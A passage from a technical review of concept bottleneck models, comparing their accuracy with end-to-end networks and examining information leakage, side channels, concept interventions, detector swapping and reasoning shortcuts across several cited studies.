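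A hard layer can preserve the detector's uncertainty. Havasi and colleagues draw 200 sets of yes-or-no values according to the detector's probabilities, run the layer on each set and average the answers. In the earlier duck example, this gives a probability of about 50% instead of a yes. Their hard model reached 79.5% on CUB, compared with 73.9% for a sequentially trained soft one. The two models aren't directly comparable, because the hard model also had a more flexible layer and trained for longer. With averaging, however, each decision depends on 200 runs of the layer, so there is no single path to show the user.

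### From annotated concepts to generated ones

Koh and colleagues made the early matched comparisons in 2020, using the same base network and training data for the hybrid and the end-to-end model. The hybrid was slightly better on knee x-rays. On birds, it was 2.4 points less accurate than the end-to-end model with joint training and more than 6 points less accurate with the other two training regimes.

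Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, tried to remove the loss by giving each concept more room. Their network computes two lists of numbers for every concept, v⁺ for when it is present and v⁻ for when it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

v = p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻.

In the image experiments, each list has 16 numbers, so the final layer takes 1,792 numbers as input for CUB's 112 concepts. Only the 112 concept probabilities have names. The lists change from image to image, so they can contain much more information than whether a concept is present.

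One test of the concept embedding model used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Eight yes-or-no attributes of a face defined 256 classes, but the model received labels for only six of the attributes, which left four possible classes even when all six were known. The model was about 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. On an artificial task with incomplete concepts, it beat models with one number per concept by up to 45 points. The models all predicted the concepts about equally well, so the extra accuracy must have come from information beyond the concepts' presence or absence.

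More recent systems avoid annotation. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists concepts based on the class names. A vision-language model, trained to match images with text, scores how well each training image fits each concept. A small network then learns to predict those scores from the output of a ready-made image encoder, and a weighted sum of the predicted scores determines the class. The comparison model is a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted directly to the encoder's output.

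| Source | Test | Detector | Concepts | Training | Hybrid | Comparison model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Knee x-rays (error) | ResNet-18 | 10, annotated | Joint | 0.418 | 0.441 | Hybrid better by 0.023 |
| Koh and colleagues | CUB | Inception-v3 | 112, annotated | Joint | 80.1% | 82.5% | 2.4 |
| Koh and colleagues | CUB | Inception-v3 | 112, annotated | Independent | 76.0% | 82.5% | 6.5 |
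| Koh and colleagues | CUB | Inception-v3 | 112, annotated | Sequential | 75.7% | 82.5% | 6.8 |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | CelebA | ResNet-34 | 6, annotated | Joint, with embeddings | – | – | About −5 |
| Tapli and colleagues | ImageNet100 | ResNet-50, SigLIP | Generated | Sequential | 90.1% | 91.3% | 1.2 |
| Tapli and colleagues | ImageNet100 | ResNet-50, SAIL | Generated | Sequential | 85.6% | 91.3% | 5.7 |
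| Tapli and colleagues | ImageNet100 | Perception Encoder, SigLIP | Generated | Sequential | 96.1% | 96.6% | 0.4 |
| Tapli and colleagues | Places365 | ResNet-50, SAIL | Generated | Sequential | 35.4% | 47.3% | 11.9 |

ImageNet100 has 100 kinds of object, and Places365 has 365 kinds of scene. SigLIP and SAIL are the vision-language models that produced the concept scores. The knee x-ray figures are typical errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3, so the hybrid's advantage there is small.

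The end-to-end networks in the rows from 2020 and 2022 were at a disadvantage because they were trained without the concept labels. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicted the concepts as a side task but didn't have to base its decision on them. It reached 83.8% on CUB and an error of 0.425 on the x-rays. Compared with this network, the joint model loses 3.7 points on CUB instead of 2.4, and its advantage on the x-rays shrinks from 0.023 to 0.007. Part of the bottleneck's apparent benefit therefore comes from the extra labels, which may also explain part of the 5-point advantage on CelebA.

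Tapli and colleagues tried four encoders with four vision-language models on ImageNet100, using the same concept names throughout. The accuracy gap ranged from 0.4 to 5.7 points. With the ResNet encoder, replacing SAIL with SigLIP closed most of the gap, so accuracy depended on the quality of the concept scores as well as the choice of concepts.

They also trained the final layer to match the linear probe's outputs as well as the correct answers. On the ResNet encoder with SAIL, this raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5% on ImageNet100 and from 33.6% to 35.4% on Places365. Only the final layer was affected, so the gain came from making better use of the same concept scores.

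### Why the gaps can't be ranked

The rows of the table can't be ranked by the last column because the comparison models differ. A linear probe leaves the encoder unchanged, while Koh and colleagues trained their end-to-end network on the task itself. A gap of 0.4 points from a linear probe does not show how far the hybrid would fall behind a network whose encoder had been retrained for the same classes.

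The base network can matter more than the bottleneck. On Places365, Tapli and colleagues' hybrid reached 54.6% with the newer Perception Encoder, 19 points more than their ResNet hybrid and 7 points more than the ResNet linear probe. A paper that compared its new hybrid with an old end-to-end model could therefore report a negative accuracy gap without having improved the bottleneck.

The concept list has a similar effect. LaBo, which scores its concepts with the vision-language model CLIP, reached 81.0% accuracy on CUB in its original paper. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, restricted it to the standard 112 attributes and measured an F1 score of 0.27. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. Debole and colleagues point out that the original evaluations of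 such methods used lists of up to ten thousand generated concepts. They also attribute the low score to LaBo's encoder, which, unlike those of its competitors, was not pretrained on CUB.

Training settings also affect accuracy, even with the same data and concepts. Havasi and colleagues trained joint models on CUB with different values of λ, the weight on predicting the concepts correctly. Accuracy was 75.4% at λ = 1 and 82.7% at λ = 0.1, a difference three times the gap that Koh and colleagues reported for joint training. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on λ, which they set to 0.01 for CUB and 1 for the knee x-rays. Koh and colleagues had chosen the same two values to make the decisions as accurate as possible while keeping the concepts accurate.

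Finally, some models have a side channel or something close to one, like the unnamed numbers in a concept embedding model, so their accuracy belongs to a system that is only partly readable. Saralajew and colleagues trained a concept embedding model on CUB and got 76.9% accuracy, against 72.6% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model with the same base network. When they fitted a weighted sum to only the visible concept values of each model, the scores were 69.7% and 69.0%, so the embedding model's lead fell from 4.3 points to 0.7.

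### What a small gap can hide

Leakage can close an accuracy gap without improving the concept predictions. Havasi and colleagues' joint model with λ = 0.01 named 82.1% of the birds correctly but predicted every concept correctly in only 0.1% of photographs. Their hard model with linked concept predictions was almost as accurate, at 81.7%, and predicted every concept correctly in 81.4% of photographs.

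Saralajew and colleagues built a detector that could look only at small patches of a bird photograph, which makes it harder to infer each concept from the whole bird. A weighted sum of its concept values identified species with 43% accuracy, compared with 72% for a similar detector that saw the whole image. Training the patch detector jointly on species and concepts raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. They warn that changing the base network may alter more than patch size, so the 29-point difference is only a rough measure of what the wider view contributed.

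Tapli and colleagues replaced a list of generated concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with terms from Roman law. When the concept detector was a plain weighted sum of the encoder's features, the model still classified more than 85% of ImageNet100 images correctly. This is possible because, if the features are h, the detector's weights A and the final layer's weights B, the output is B(Ah), which equals (BA)h, a single weighted sum of the features. Each random string provides another mixture of those features, and with enough mixtures the final layer can reproduce any weighted sum of the original features, whatever the mixtures are labelled.

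Their remedy is to put a non-linear step inside the detector, so that the two sets of weights no longer merge into one. Accuracy then drops by roughly 25 points with random strings, from about 85% with sensible concepts, but it is still around 60% in a task with 100 classes. Accuracy therefore depends partly on the concepts, but a good score remains weak evidence that they are meaningful.

Debole and colleagues found the same disconnect with real attribute names. On CUB, a bottleneck trained on expert annotations had an F1 score of 0.69 for species, and one trained on CLIP's scores for the same 112 attributes had 0.68. The first bottleneck's concept values matched the annotations much better, scoring 0.91 against the second's 0.25 on their measure, where 1 is perfect.

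### Does there have to be a trade-off?

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, because many different models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. The designer then has to search for that model instead of settling for the first accurate one.

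The argument makes a readable model likely, but it doesn't prove that one exists for every problem. There is good evidence that one exists for tables of meaningful columns. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. The rule sets that DR-Net learned from such tables also support this.

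Knab and colleagues say that full interpretability is often impractical for inputs as complex as images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded from their experiments that all earlier concept bottleneck models faced significant trade-offs. A readable model is harder to find when a detector has to learn the variables that a table would supply as columns.

Having many good models of the raw pixels doesn't help if the concepts lack information that would change the decision. The designer can add concepts, but a list of ten thousand is hardly more readable than the network it replaces. Knab and colleagues make the same point about complicated final layers. Adding concepts or complicating the final layer recovers accuracy but gives up some of the simplicity that justified the bottleneck.

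The abundance of good models is also a drawback, because high accuracy doesn't show that a model's concept layer is meaningful. Some of the many accurate models for ImageNet100 have concepts that are random strings. This problem barely arises for a table of ages and past offences, because "age" already means age before training begins.

For text, the accuracy loss falls somewhere in between. SemTree scored within about half a point of its judge's direct answers, but a language model still made the difficult judgment at each node. Accuracy is easier to preserve when each "concept" is a question that already covers much of the decision.

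On present evidence, Rudin's claim holds well for tabular data, and it holds for images where specialists have already identified a sufficient set of concepts. For other images, the accuracy gap can be very small, but there is not yet enough evidence to assume that the concepts in the models with the smallest gaps match their names.

### Where rules can win

A hybrid has the best chance of matching a neural network's accuracy when the concepts define the target. Radiologists grade knee arthritis by looking for the same signs that Koh and colleagues used as concepts. The concepts therefore omit little that affects the grade, and the network doesn't have to learn the grading scheme from examples. Similarly, the diving rules matched a neural network at recognising dives because somersaults and twists define a dive.

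Even when fixed rules define the target, the detector can still make errors. Havasi and colleagues tested models that predict a hospital early-warning score, which adds points for abnormal vital signs, such as 3 for severe hypotension (very low blood pressure) and 1 for a mild fever. The score can be calculated by addition from the true values of 22 concepts. Their best model predicted the score exactly in only 48.5% of cases and got all the concepts right in 41.0%. They report no end-to-end result, so the accuracy gap between the two approaches is unknown, but the errors must come almost entirely from predicting the concepts.

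Concepts can also make up for a shortage of data. On the knee x-rays, a sequentially trained hybrid needed only about a quarter of the training images to match the end-to-end network. CUB showed no such advantage. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case, in which the concepts are weighted sums of d input numbers plus noise, and the target is a weighted sum of k concepts plus noise. With plenty of data, the avoidable error of an independently trained hybrid, divided by that of a direct model, is at most

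((k/d) · σ²_Y + σ²_C) / (σ²_Y + σ²_C),

where σ²_C is the noise in the concepts and σ²_Y the noise in the target. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and a target ten times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most 0.10. If the concepts are ten times as noisy as the target, the limit is 0.91, and most of the guaranteed advantage is gone. The formula assumes that the concepts are complete, so it describes the benefit of good concepts and leaves out the cost of bad ones.

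The hybrids had their largest advantage when the backgrounds changed between training and testing. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species always appeared in one kind of place, such as a forest path. For the test, they shuffled the places among the species. The end-to-end network's accuracy was 37.3%, while the joint and independent hybrids both reached 51.8%. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the detector was trained on that attribute against many backgrounds and was less likely to rely on any of them.

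All the models did much worse than on ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection. If "forest path" had been one of the concepts, the hybrid could have learned the same shortcut as the end-to-end network, although someone reading its weights might have noticed.

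## Can detector outputs carry hidden information past the rules?

Suppose a detector scores photographs of cats and dogs for fur. Every animal pictured has fur, and the detector outputs 0.91 for cats and 0.99 for dogs. Both values mean "present", so the concept shouldn't help separate the two. But a decision tree that receives the soft values can split at 0.95 and classify every photograph correctly. Its trace would be exact ("fur above 0.95, so dog"), yet the decision wouldn't depend on whether the animal has fur.

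This is called leakage. If cats and dogs are equally common, the true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer and the soft value removes it, so the value leaks 1 bit. Havasi and colleagues describe a similar case in which the detector rates "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs.

Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. If a user sees a fur value of 0.91, checks that the animal has fur and sets the value to 1.0, the tree changes a correct "cat" to "dog".

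### Why training produces leakage

Joint training rewards this kind of code. The usual concept penalty for a concept that is present is −ln ĉ, which is 0.010 for a value of 0.99 and 0.094 for 0.91. Using the lower value for cats therefore adds about 0.04 to the average concept penalty. If the final layer can use the code, the task penalty falls from 0.69, its value when guessing between two classes, to almost zero. The code therefore lowers the total penalty unless λ, the weight on the concept penalty, is above about 16. With values of 0.98 and 0.99, the code adds less to the concept penalty, and λ would have to be above 130 to outweigh the gain.

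Leakage can also arise in sequential training, where the detector gets no training signal from the decision layer. If fur is harder to make out on short-haired cats, a well-calibrated detector will be less confident that fur is present in images of cats than in images of dogs. A decision tree trained on those outputs can use the difference to tell the two classes apart.

Parisini and colleagues show how the effect grows in a small artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the correct decision is y = c₁ OR c₂. They plotted the detector's values for the first concept under three kinds of training:

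- With independent training and hard values, the detector's outputs lay close to 0 or 1, as the true concept does, apart from a cluster of uncertain cases near 0.5.
- With joint training at λ = 1, the values also varied with the second concept and with the correct decision.
- At λ = 0.01, the values followed the decision more closely than they followed the concept.

The first two detectors had almost the same concept accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5, so the usual check would not have shown the difference between them.

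### Two scores for leakage

Parisini and colleagues distinguish between information that leaks from the task and information that leaks from other concepts. Their concepts–task leakage score, CTL, compares how much the detected concept and the true concept each reveal about the decision:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

In the OR task, suppose each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. The decision then has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the true first concept provides 0.31 bits, or 38%, of that information. If the detected value completely determines the decision, it provides 100%, so CTL is the difference, 0.62.

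The interconcept leakage score, ICL, makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

The two true concepts in this version of the OR task are independent. If both detected values copied the decision, they would be identical and ICL would be 1. Averaging over all concepts, or all pairs of concepts, gives the scores for a whole model.

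These scores can miss leakage. CTL is a difference, so a detector that misses much of the real concept can still score zero if it leaks a similar amount of other information. CTL is also computed for one concept at a time, so it can miss information hidden in the relationship between two outputs, such as those for "fur" and "tail".

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid both problems by estimating I(y; ĉ | c) for the full list of concepts. They train one classifier to predict the decision from the true concepts alone and another to predict it from the true and detected concepts together. They estimate leakage by how much better the second classifier predicts than the first. The estimate generally tracked the amount of leakage they had put into artificial data, but it depended on the type of classifier and was sometimes negative,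 which the true quantity cannot be. They did not test the method on real data.

### What happens when a program corrects the concepts

Researchers often test for leakage with an intervention curve. A program replaces the detected concepts with the true ones, one at a time, and records the accuracy after each replacement. If the final layer uses the concepts as named, accuracy should rise.

Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values in tests on bird photographs and hospital records. Accuracy rose for hard models and for independently trained soft ones. It quickly fell for sequentially and jointly trained soft models, which still made mistakes when every concept was correct, because the true values had overwritten the information that their final layers relied on.

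Parisini and colleagues give a more extreme example. They trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both got every concept and every decision right. When the program set all the concepts to their true values, the first model was unaffected, but the second fell 67 points short of a layer trained on true concepts. Every value was already on the correct side of 0.5, so the program only changed numbers such as 0.8 to 1.

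Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on the 3D shapes, and was 0.72 on CUB. ICL's ranged from 0.41 to 0.86. The correlation for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and the score was clearly positive even for hard models with no leakage. CTL is therefore a useful warning, but its correlation of 0.49 on skin lesions accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models.

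A falling intervention curve is strong evidence of leakage, but a rising one doesn't rule it out. The concept embedding models described earlier, which represent each concept by two lists of numbers, can leak heavily and still respond well to corrections. The training procedure sets some concepts to their true values, which selects the list that matches the truth. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, including CUB, the matching list contained more information about the decision than the other. A correction can therefore improve the answer by selecting the more informative list, regardless of what the concept means. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage.

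### The main causes

Parisini and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time and found four causes:

- Weak concept supervision: leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. Very high values made training unreliable. On one artificial dataset with λ at 10 or more, only three of five training runs got above 90% accuracy.
- Concept values that can hold too much: a yes-or-no concept needs 1 bit, but a probability can store more and an unbounded logit more again. The lowest leakage that logit models could reach was higher than for models with probabilities.
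- Missing concepts: removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- A final layer that is too simple: when the true rule wasn't a weighted sum but the layer was, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons.

The last result weakens the case for choosing a weighted sum for its readability. If the sum can't express the real rule, joint training can move the missing logic into the detector, where nobody can read it. The detector's outputs then no longer mean what their names suggest, even though the layer that combines them is still simple.

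Parisini and colleagues recommend testing several kinds of final layer on the true concepts before building the full system. If only complex layers do well, a simple one will probably cause leakage.

### Side channels

With a side channel, the decision becomes ŷ = f(ĉ, z), where z is a list of unnamed numbers computed from the input. Researchers call such systems hybrid concept bottleneck models. The side channel is visible in the design, unlike a code hidden in the value for "fur", but its contents are just as hard to read.

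Scores that examine only the concept values can miss a side channel. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated CTL and ICL for four designs on an artificial benchmark. An ordinary concept bottleneck model had a CTL of 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098. An energy-based model, ECBM, appeared to have by far the least leakage, with a CTL of 0.002 and an ICL of zero, but this was because it predicted the decision from the image instead of from its concepts.

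Havasi and colleagues designed a more controlled side channel with up to 100 additional yes-or-no values, which the system learns without labels. A small network learns to predict these values from the named concepts alone. A user can run the system with the real values, or replace them with the predictions to get a decision based only on named concepts. The difference in performance between the two runs shows how much the system depends on the unnamed values.

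When Havasi and colleagues removed concepts from their datasets, the side channel restored a hard model's accuracy to the level of a leaky soft one. Corrections still worked, but they were less effective on CUB when the model had only one or two groups of named concepts.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use hard values, so that 0.91 and 0.99 both become "yes". This can reduce accuracy, as the previous section showed, and it may not stop all leakage. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that still found leakage with hard values, though it was weaker. For example, if a detector often misses the tail on cats, a layer trained on its outputs can learn to treat "no tail" as a sign of a cat.

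Independent training prevents this because the layer is never trained on the detector's mistakes. Parisini and colleagues treat the combination of hard values and independent training as free of leakage by construction, and both of their scores were close to zero for such models. But the layer also can't adjust to the detector's errors or make up for missing concepts.

Havasi and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy with linked concept predictions and a side channel, but these additions make training slower. On CUB, their reported times work out to about 53 minutes for a soft model and almost five hours for a hard model with both additions. On the hospital records, training took about 19 times as long.

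Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow some leakage but show where it enters the decision. Their method has three main steps:

1. Grow a decision tree on the true yes-or-no concepts. None of its splits can depend on leakage.
2. At each leaf, take the training cases that ended there and replace the concepts on their path with the detector's calibrated probabilities. Concepts that weren't on the path keep their true values.
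3. Try to grow a smaller tree from that leaf, with the same minimum number of cases per group as before. If it finds a useful split on a probability, that split depends on leakage.

The information gain of the new split measures the leakage. For example, a leaf for "fur AND tail" might contain 50 cats and 50 dogs, and a split at "fur above 0.95" might divide them into one group of 45 dogs and five cats and another of 45 cats and five dogs. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the split leaks about 0.53 bits. A reader can see that the path was sound up to "fur AND tail" and depended on the detector's confidence after that.

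The minimum group size should stay the same, because a tree with a looser limit might split further even without leakage. A split found on a small group could also be a coincidence in the training data, so it would be sensible to check the gain on new cases. The method can also be used on a jointly trained model after training, but the probabilities are harder to interpret because training may have shifted them to help the decision.

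### Swapping detectors between models

If two systems use the same concept names in the same way, their parts should be interchangeable. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this by training several models separately and connecting one model's detector to another's final layer. Hidden information that only a detector's own final layer can decode should become unusable after the swap.

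Swapping decision layers among five joint models trained on CUB with λ = 1 lowered average accuracy by 0.49 points, from 70.7% for the original pairs to 70.2% for all 20 mismatched pairs. The weakest detector scored 66% to 68% with every layer, so the quality of the detector mattered more than whether it had been trained with the layer.

The result was very different on an artificial dataset of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five possible answers:

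| λ | Accuracy with own detector | Accuracy with another model's detector | Concept values that match the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With weak supervision, the swapped models did no better than guessing (20%). The detectors' yes-or-no values were right only about half the time, yet the original models were almost perfect. Results varied widely between pairs at low λ. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez attribute this to each model learning its own arrangement of the concepts, so that a few pairs matched by luck.

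The reassuring result on CUB is limited because Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested it only at λ = 1, whereas Koh and colleagues had used 0.01 for their joint model on birds. The test also can't detect a shortcut that all the detectors share. If wings always appear against a blue background, every detector may learn to recognize "wings" from the background, and the swap will still succeed.

High average agreement can also hide disagreement about individual images. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five CUB detectors gave "grey legs" values of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The system misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird, and the detectors' disagreement about its legs accounted for a large share of the uncertainty in that answer.

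As a remedy, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained one detector with five final layers at once and randomly hid a fifth of the concept values from each layer. A code then has to work for all five layers, even when parts of it are missing. On the artificial task, accuracy after a swap rose from 26.1% to 48.6% at λ = 0.1, but reached only 27.1% at λ = 0.01. A further penalty for relying on unreliable concepts brought small gains on the artificial task but lowered accuracy on CUB from 71.4% to 69.2%. Stronger concept supervision worked far better than either change when good labels were available.

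### The case for keeping some leakage

Most of this research treats leakage as a defect, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should control it instead of trying to remove it.

A model's set of concepts can be incomplete because annotation is expensive and designers can't always know in advance which concepts a task will need. Generated concept lists also leave gaps, and any gap can limit accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability, and concludes that a practical model has to get the missing information from somewhere else.

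Leakage is "benign", on this account, if it meets two conditions. To state them, Espinosa Zarlenga divides the final layer's inputs into a part for each named concept, which an intervention changes, and a remainder R, which it leaves alone:

- Sufficiency: R contains all the information about the decision that is in the input but not in the concepts, so I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
- Localisation: what each concept contributes to the decision stays in the part that an intervention changes. If R also recorded that a bird had black wings, correcting the value for "black wings" might have little effect.

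To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task penalty during training. The program sets every named concept to its true value, leaves R as it is, and penalizes wrong decisions. With a flexible enough final layer, the lowest possible penalty is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so reducing the penalty means increasing the useful information in R.

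Localisation is harder to guarantee. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it emerges because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If training keeps supplying the true concepts in fixed positions, it is simpler for the network to read them there than to encode them again elsewhere. One experiment supports this hypothesis. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without any concept penalty, but overwrote some of its internal values with the true concepts when computing the second task penalty. The network's own values in those positions came to match the concepts fairly well, scoring 80.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

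The main experiment used only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. The leaky model had a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers, called activations, and trained with the extra penalty. Espinosa Zarlenga compared it with an independently trained model that had only the 22 concepts:

| Measure | Leaky model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept score (ROC-AUC) | 93.7% | 93.9% |
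| Top-five weights shared with an independent model | 4.31 | 4.45 |

ROC-AUC is the chance that an image with a concept receives a higher value than one without it. For the last row, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and counted how many appeared on both models' lists. Two independent models from different training runs shared 4.45 inputs, and the leaky model with the extra penalty shared almost as many with an independent model. Without the extra penalty, a leaky model shared only 2.01.

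The leaky model also responded better to corrections. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts correct. Adding the penalty took little effort and lengthened training by only about 10% for a concept embedding model.

The benefit depends on interventions leaving the leaked information intact. In a test on animal photographs using only nine of 85 concepts, ordinary joint models trained with the penalty started out more accurate than independent ones, but their accuracy fell as the program corrected concepts. They had no separate remainder, so each correction erased some of the leaked information.

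### What a reader still can't see

These results show that leakage doesn't have to harm concept accuracy or interventions, but not what the 500 unnamed activations contribute to a decision. The two models detected the named concepts about equally well, so most of the 26-point difference in accuracy must come from information outside those concepts. A user who sees the 22 values and their weights can't tell whether the rest of the decision came from the bill's shape or the forest behind the bird.

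The match between the top five weights shows that the leaky model ranks the named concepts much as an independent model does, but not how much its output depends on them. Concept values lie between 0 and 1, while the extra activations have no fixed range. Doubling an activation and halving its weight leaves the output unchanged, so a small weight doesn't imply a small contribution. Even if all the extra contributions were small, 500 of them could add up to more than five large ones.

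Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. The second point is fair, but the first confuses two kinds of explanation. With hard values and a readable layer, the 22 concepts fully determine the model's decision, even when it is wrong, but they can't fully explain why the correct answer is correct. Someone checking whether the system used a forbidden or irrelevant cue needs to know how it reached its decision, and the leaky model can't show that.

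The paper also accepts that leakage can help a model exploit misleading patterns in its training data, but sets this aside as a general problem with neural networks. That is true, but people often choose a concept bottleneck in the hope of noticing such patterns, and a large side channel can hide them.

Parisini and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion about missing concepts. If the true concepts can't support accurate decisions and no more annotations are available, they advise that the task isn't suitable for a concept-based approach with that data. The better choice depends on the purpose of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's design is clearly better than one that misclassifies half the birds if the concepts are meant to let an expert pass information to an accurate model. But if they have to account for the decision, the design's extra accuracy comes from the part that nobody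 can check. Running the model with and without its side channel, as Havasi and colleagues do, would at least identify the decisions that change when the unnamed information is removed.

### When only some concepts are corrected

Espinosa Zarlenga's extra penalty covers the case in which every concept is correct, but a user will normally fix only a few. A follow-up that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), examined what happens when only some concepts have been fixed.

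They prove that the two conditions for benign leakage don't make corrections safe. For any level of harm, they can construct a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as desired, and correcting a concept increases the average error by at least that much. The conditions describe what information the values contain, but the harm depends on how the final layer uses it. Correcting a concept leaves the side channel unchanged, which can create a combination that the final layer wasn't trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that the conditions can't guarantee useful interventions without a suitable final layer, so the proof clarifies that limitation more than it overturns the original argument.

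To see how often this happens in practice, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312. For each set, they trained three hybrid models and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average task loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before any correction. Harm was more common when the chosen concepts left out more of the information needed to identify the species.

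The problem was smaller than the 91.2% suggests, because even a tiny increase in loss counted as harm. The worst increase during the corrections averaged 0.0054, while models trained without the penalty had an increase of 0.0198 after all the corrections.

Verghese and colleagues then added another penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept makes the decision worse:

max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it).

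The training procedure samples these corrections at random, from the first to the last. The model can reduce the penalty by changing the side channel and the final layer, but not by changing the concept predictions. The penalty cut the average worst increase to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while species accuracy stayed at about 78%. The average squared error of the concept predictions was 0.146, slightly worse than the 0.141 of models trained without either penalty.

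## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

A concept value can track something other than the concept it is named after, even without leakage, which adds information to the value. Hard values and a correct rule don't prevent this. Suppose a driving system has to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and its detector outputs "red light" for both. The system stops every time it should and its trace is exact, but the trace gives a red light as the reason when the system stops for a pedestrian.

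The risk depends on whether the detector learned the concept from final decisions alone, from people's labels for each concept, or from another source of labels and images.

### Concepts learned from final decisions alone

In the digit-addition example, a fixed rule let a detector learn digits from sums. Suppose instead that each pair of images is labelled only with whether the sum is odd. The rule is correct, the training set contains every pair of digits, and the same network processes both images.

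If the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd or even, a network that reads every digit correctly makes perfect decisions. So does a network that outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, and so does a network that mistakes every even digit for an odd one and every odd digit for an even one, because the two errors cancel. Given a 3 and an 8, the three networks might output 3 and 8, 1 and 0, and 4 and 5 respectively, all of which have odd sums.

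A mapping from true digits to output digits gives perfect decisions if it preserves parity for all ten digits or reverses it for all ten. Each digit has five possible outputs in either case, so 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 mappings meet this condition, and only one of them is the intended reading.

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) use the term "reasoning shortcut" for a solution that fits the training decisions as well as any model can, but whose concepts don't match the true ones. More examples of the same kind don't help, because the shortcut gets those right too.

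*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If two digits only have to add up to 3, a detector can swap 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 without breaking the rule. It cannot make such swaps if it has to predict the sum of every pair of digits. Two images of the same digit *a* have the sum 2*a*, so a network that reads both images in the same way has to output *a* for each.

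Experiments support this analysis. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) gave DeepProbLog the correct rule for each task. Trained on full sums, it had F1 scores of 0.98 for decisions and 0.99 for digits. Trained only on whether sums were odd, it scored 0.99 for decisions but 0.43 for digits. On Clevr, a set of pictures of simple 3D objects sorted into three classes by a logical formula, it scored 0.99 for decisions but 0.25 for concepts. In the last two cases, the decisions alone would have given no reason to suspect a problem.

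A shortcut causes harm when people reuse the concepts. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with the driving example but don't test it. Confusing pedestrians with red lights is harmless while both mean "stop". But if an engineer installs the same detector in an ambulance and adds a rule that the ambulance may ignore red lights in an emergency, it will treat a pedestrian as a red light and drive on. Both sets of rules are sensible, so someone who checked only the rules would approve them.

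### When the system learns the rule too

A system that learns its own rule has more ways to go wrong, because errors in the rule can compensate for errors in the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues call these combined errors joint reasoning shortcuts.

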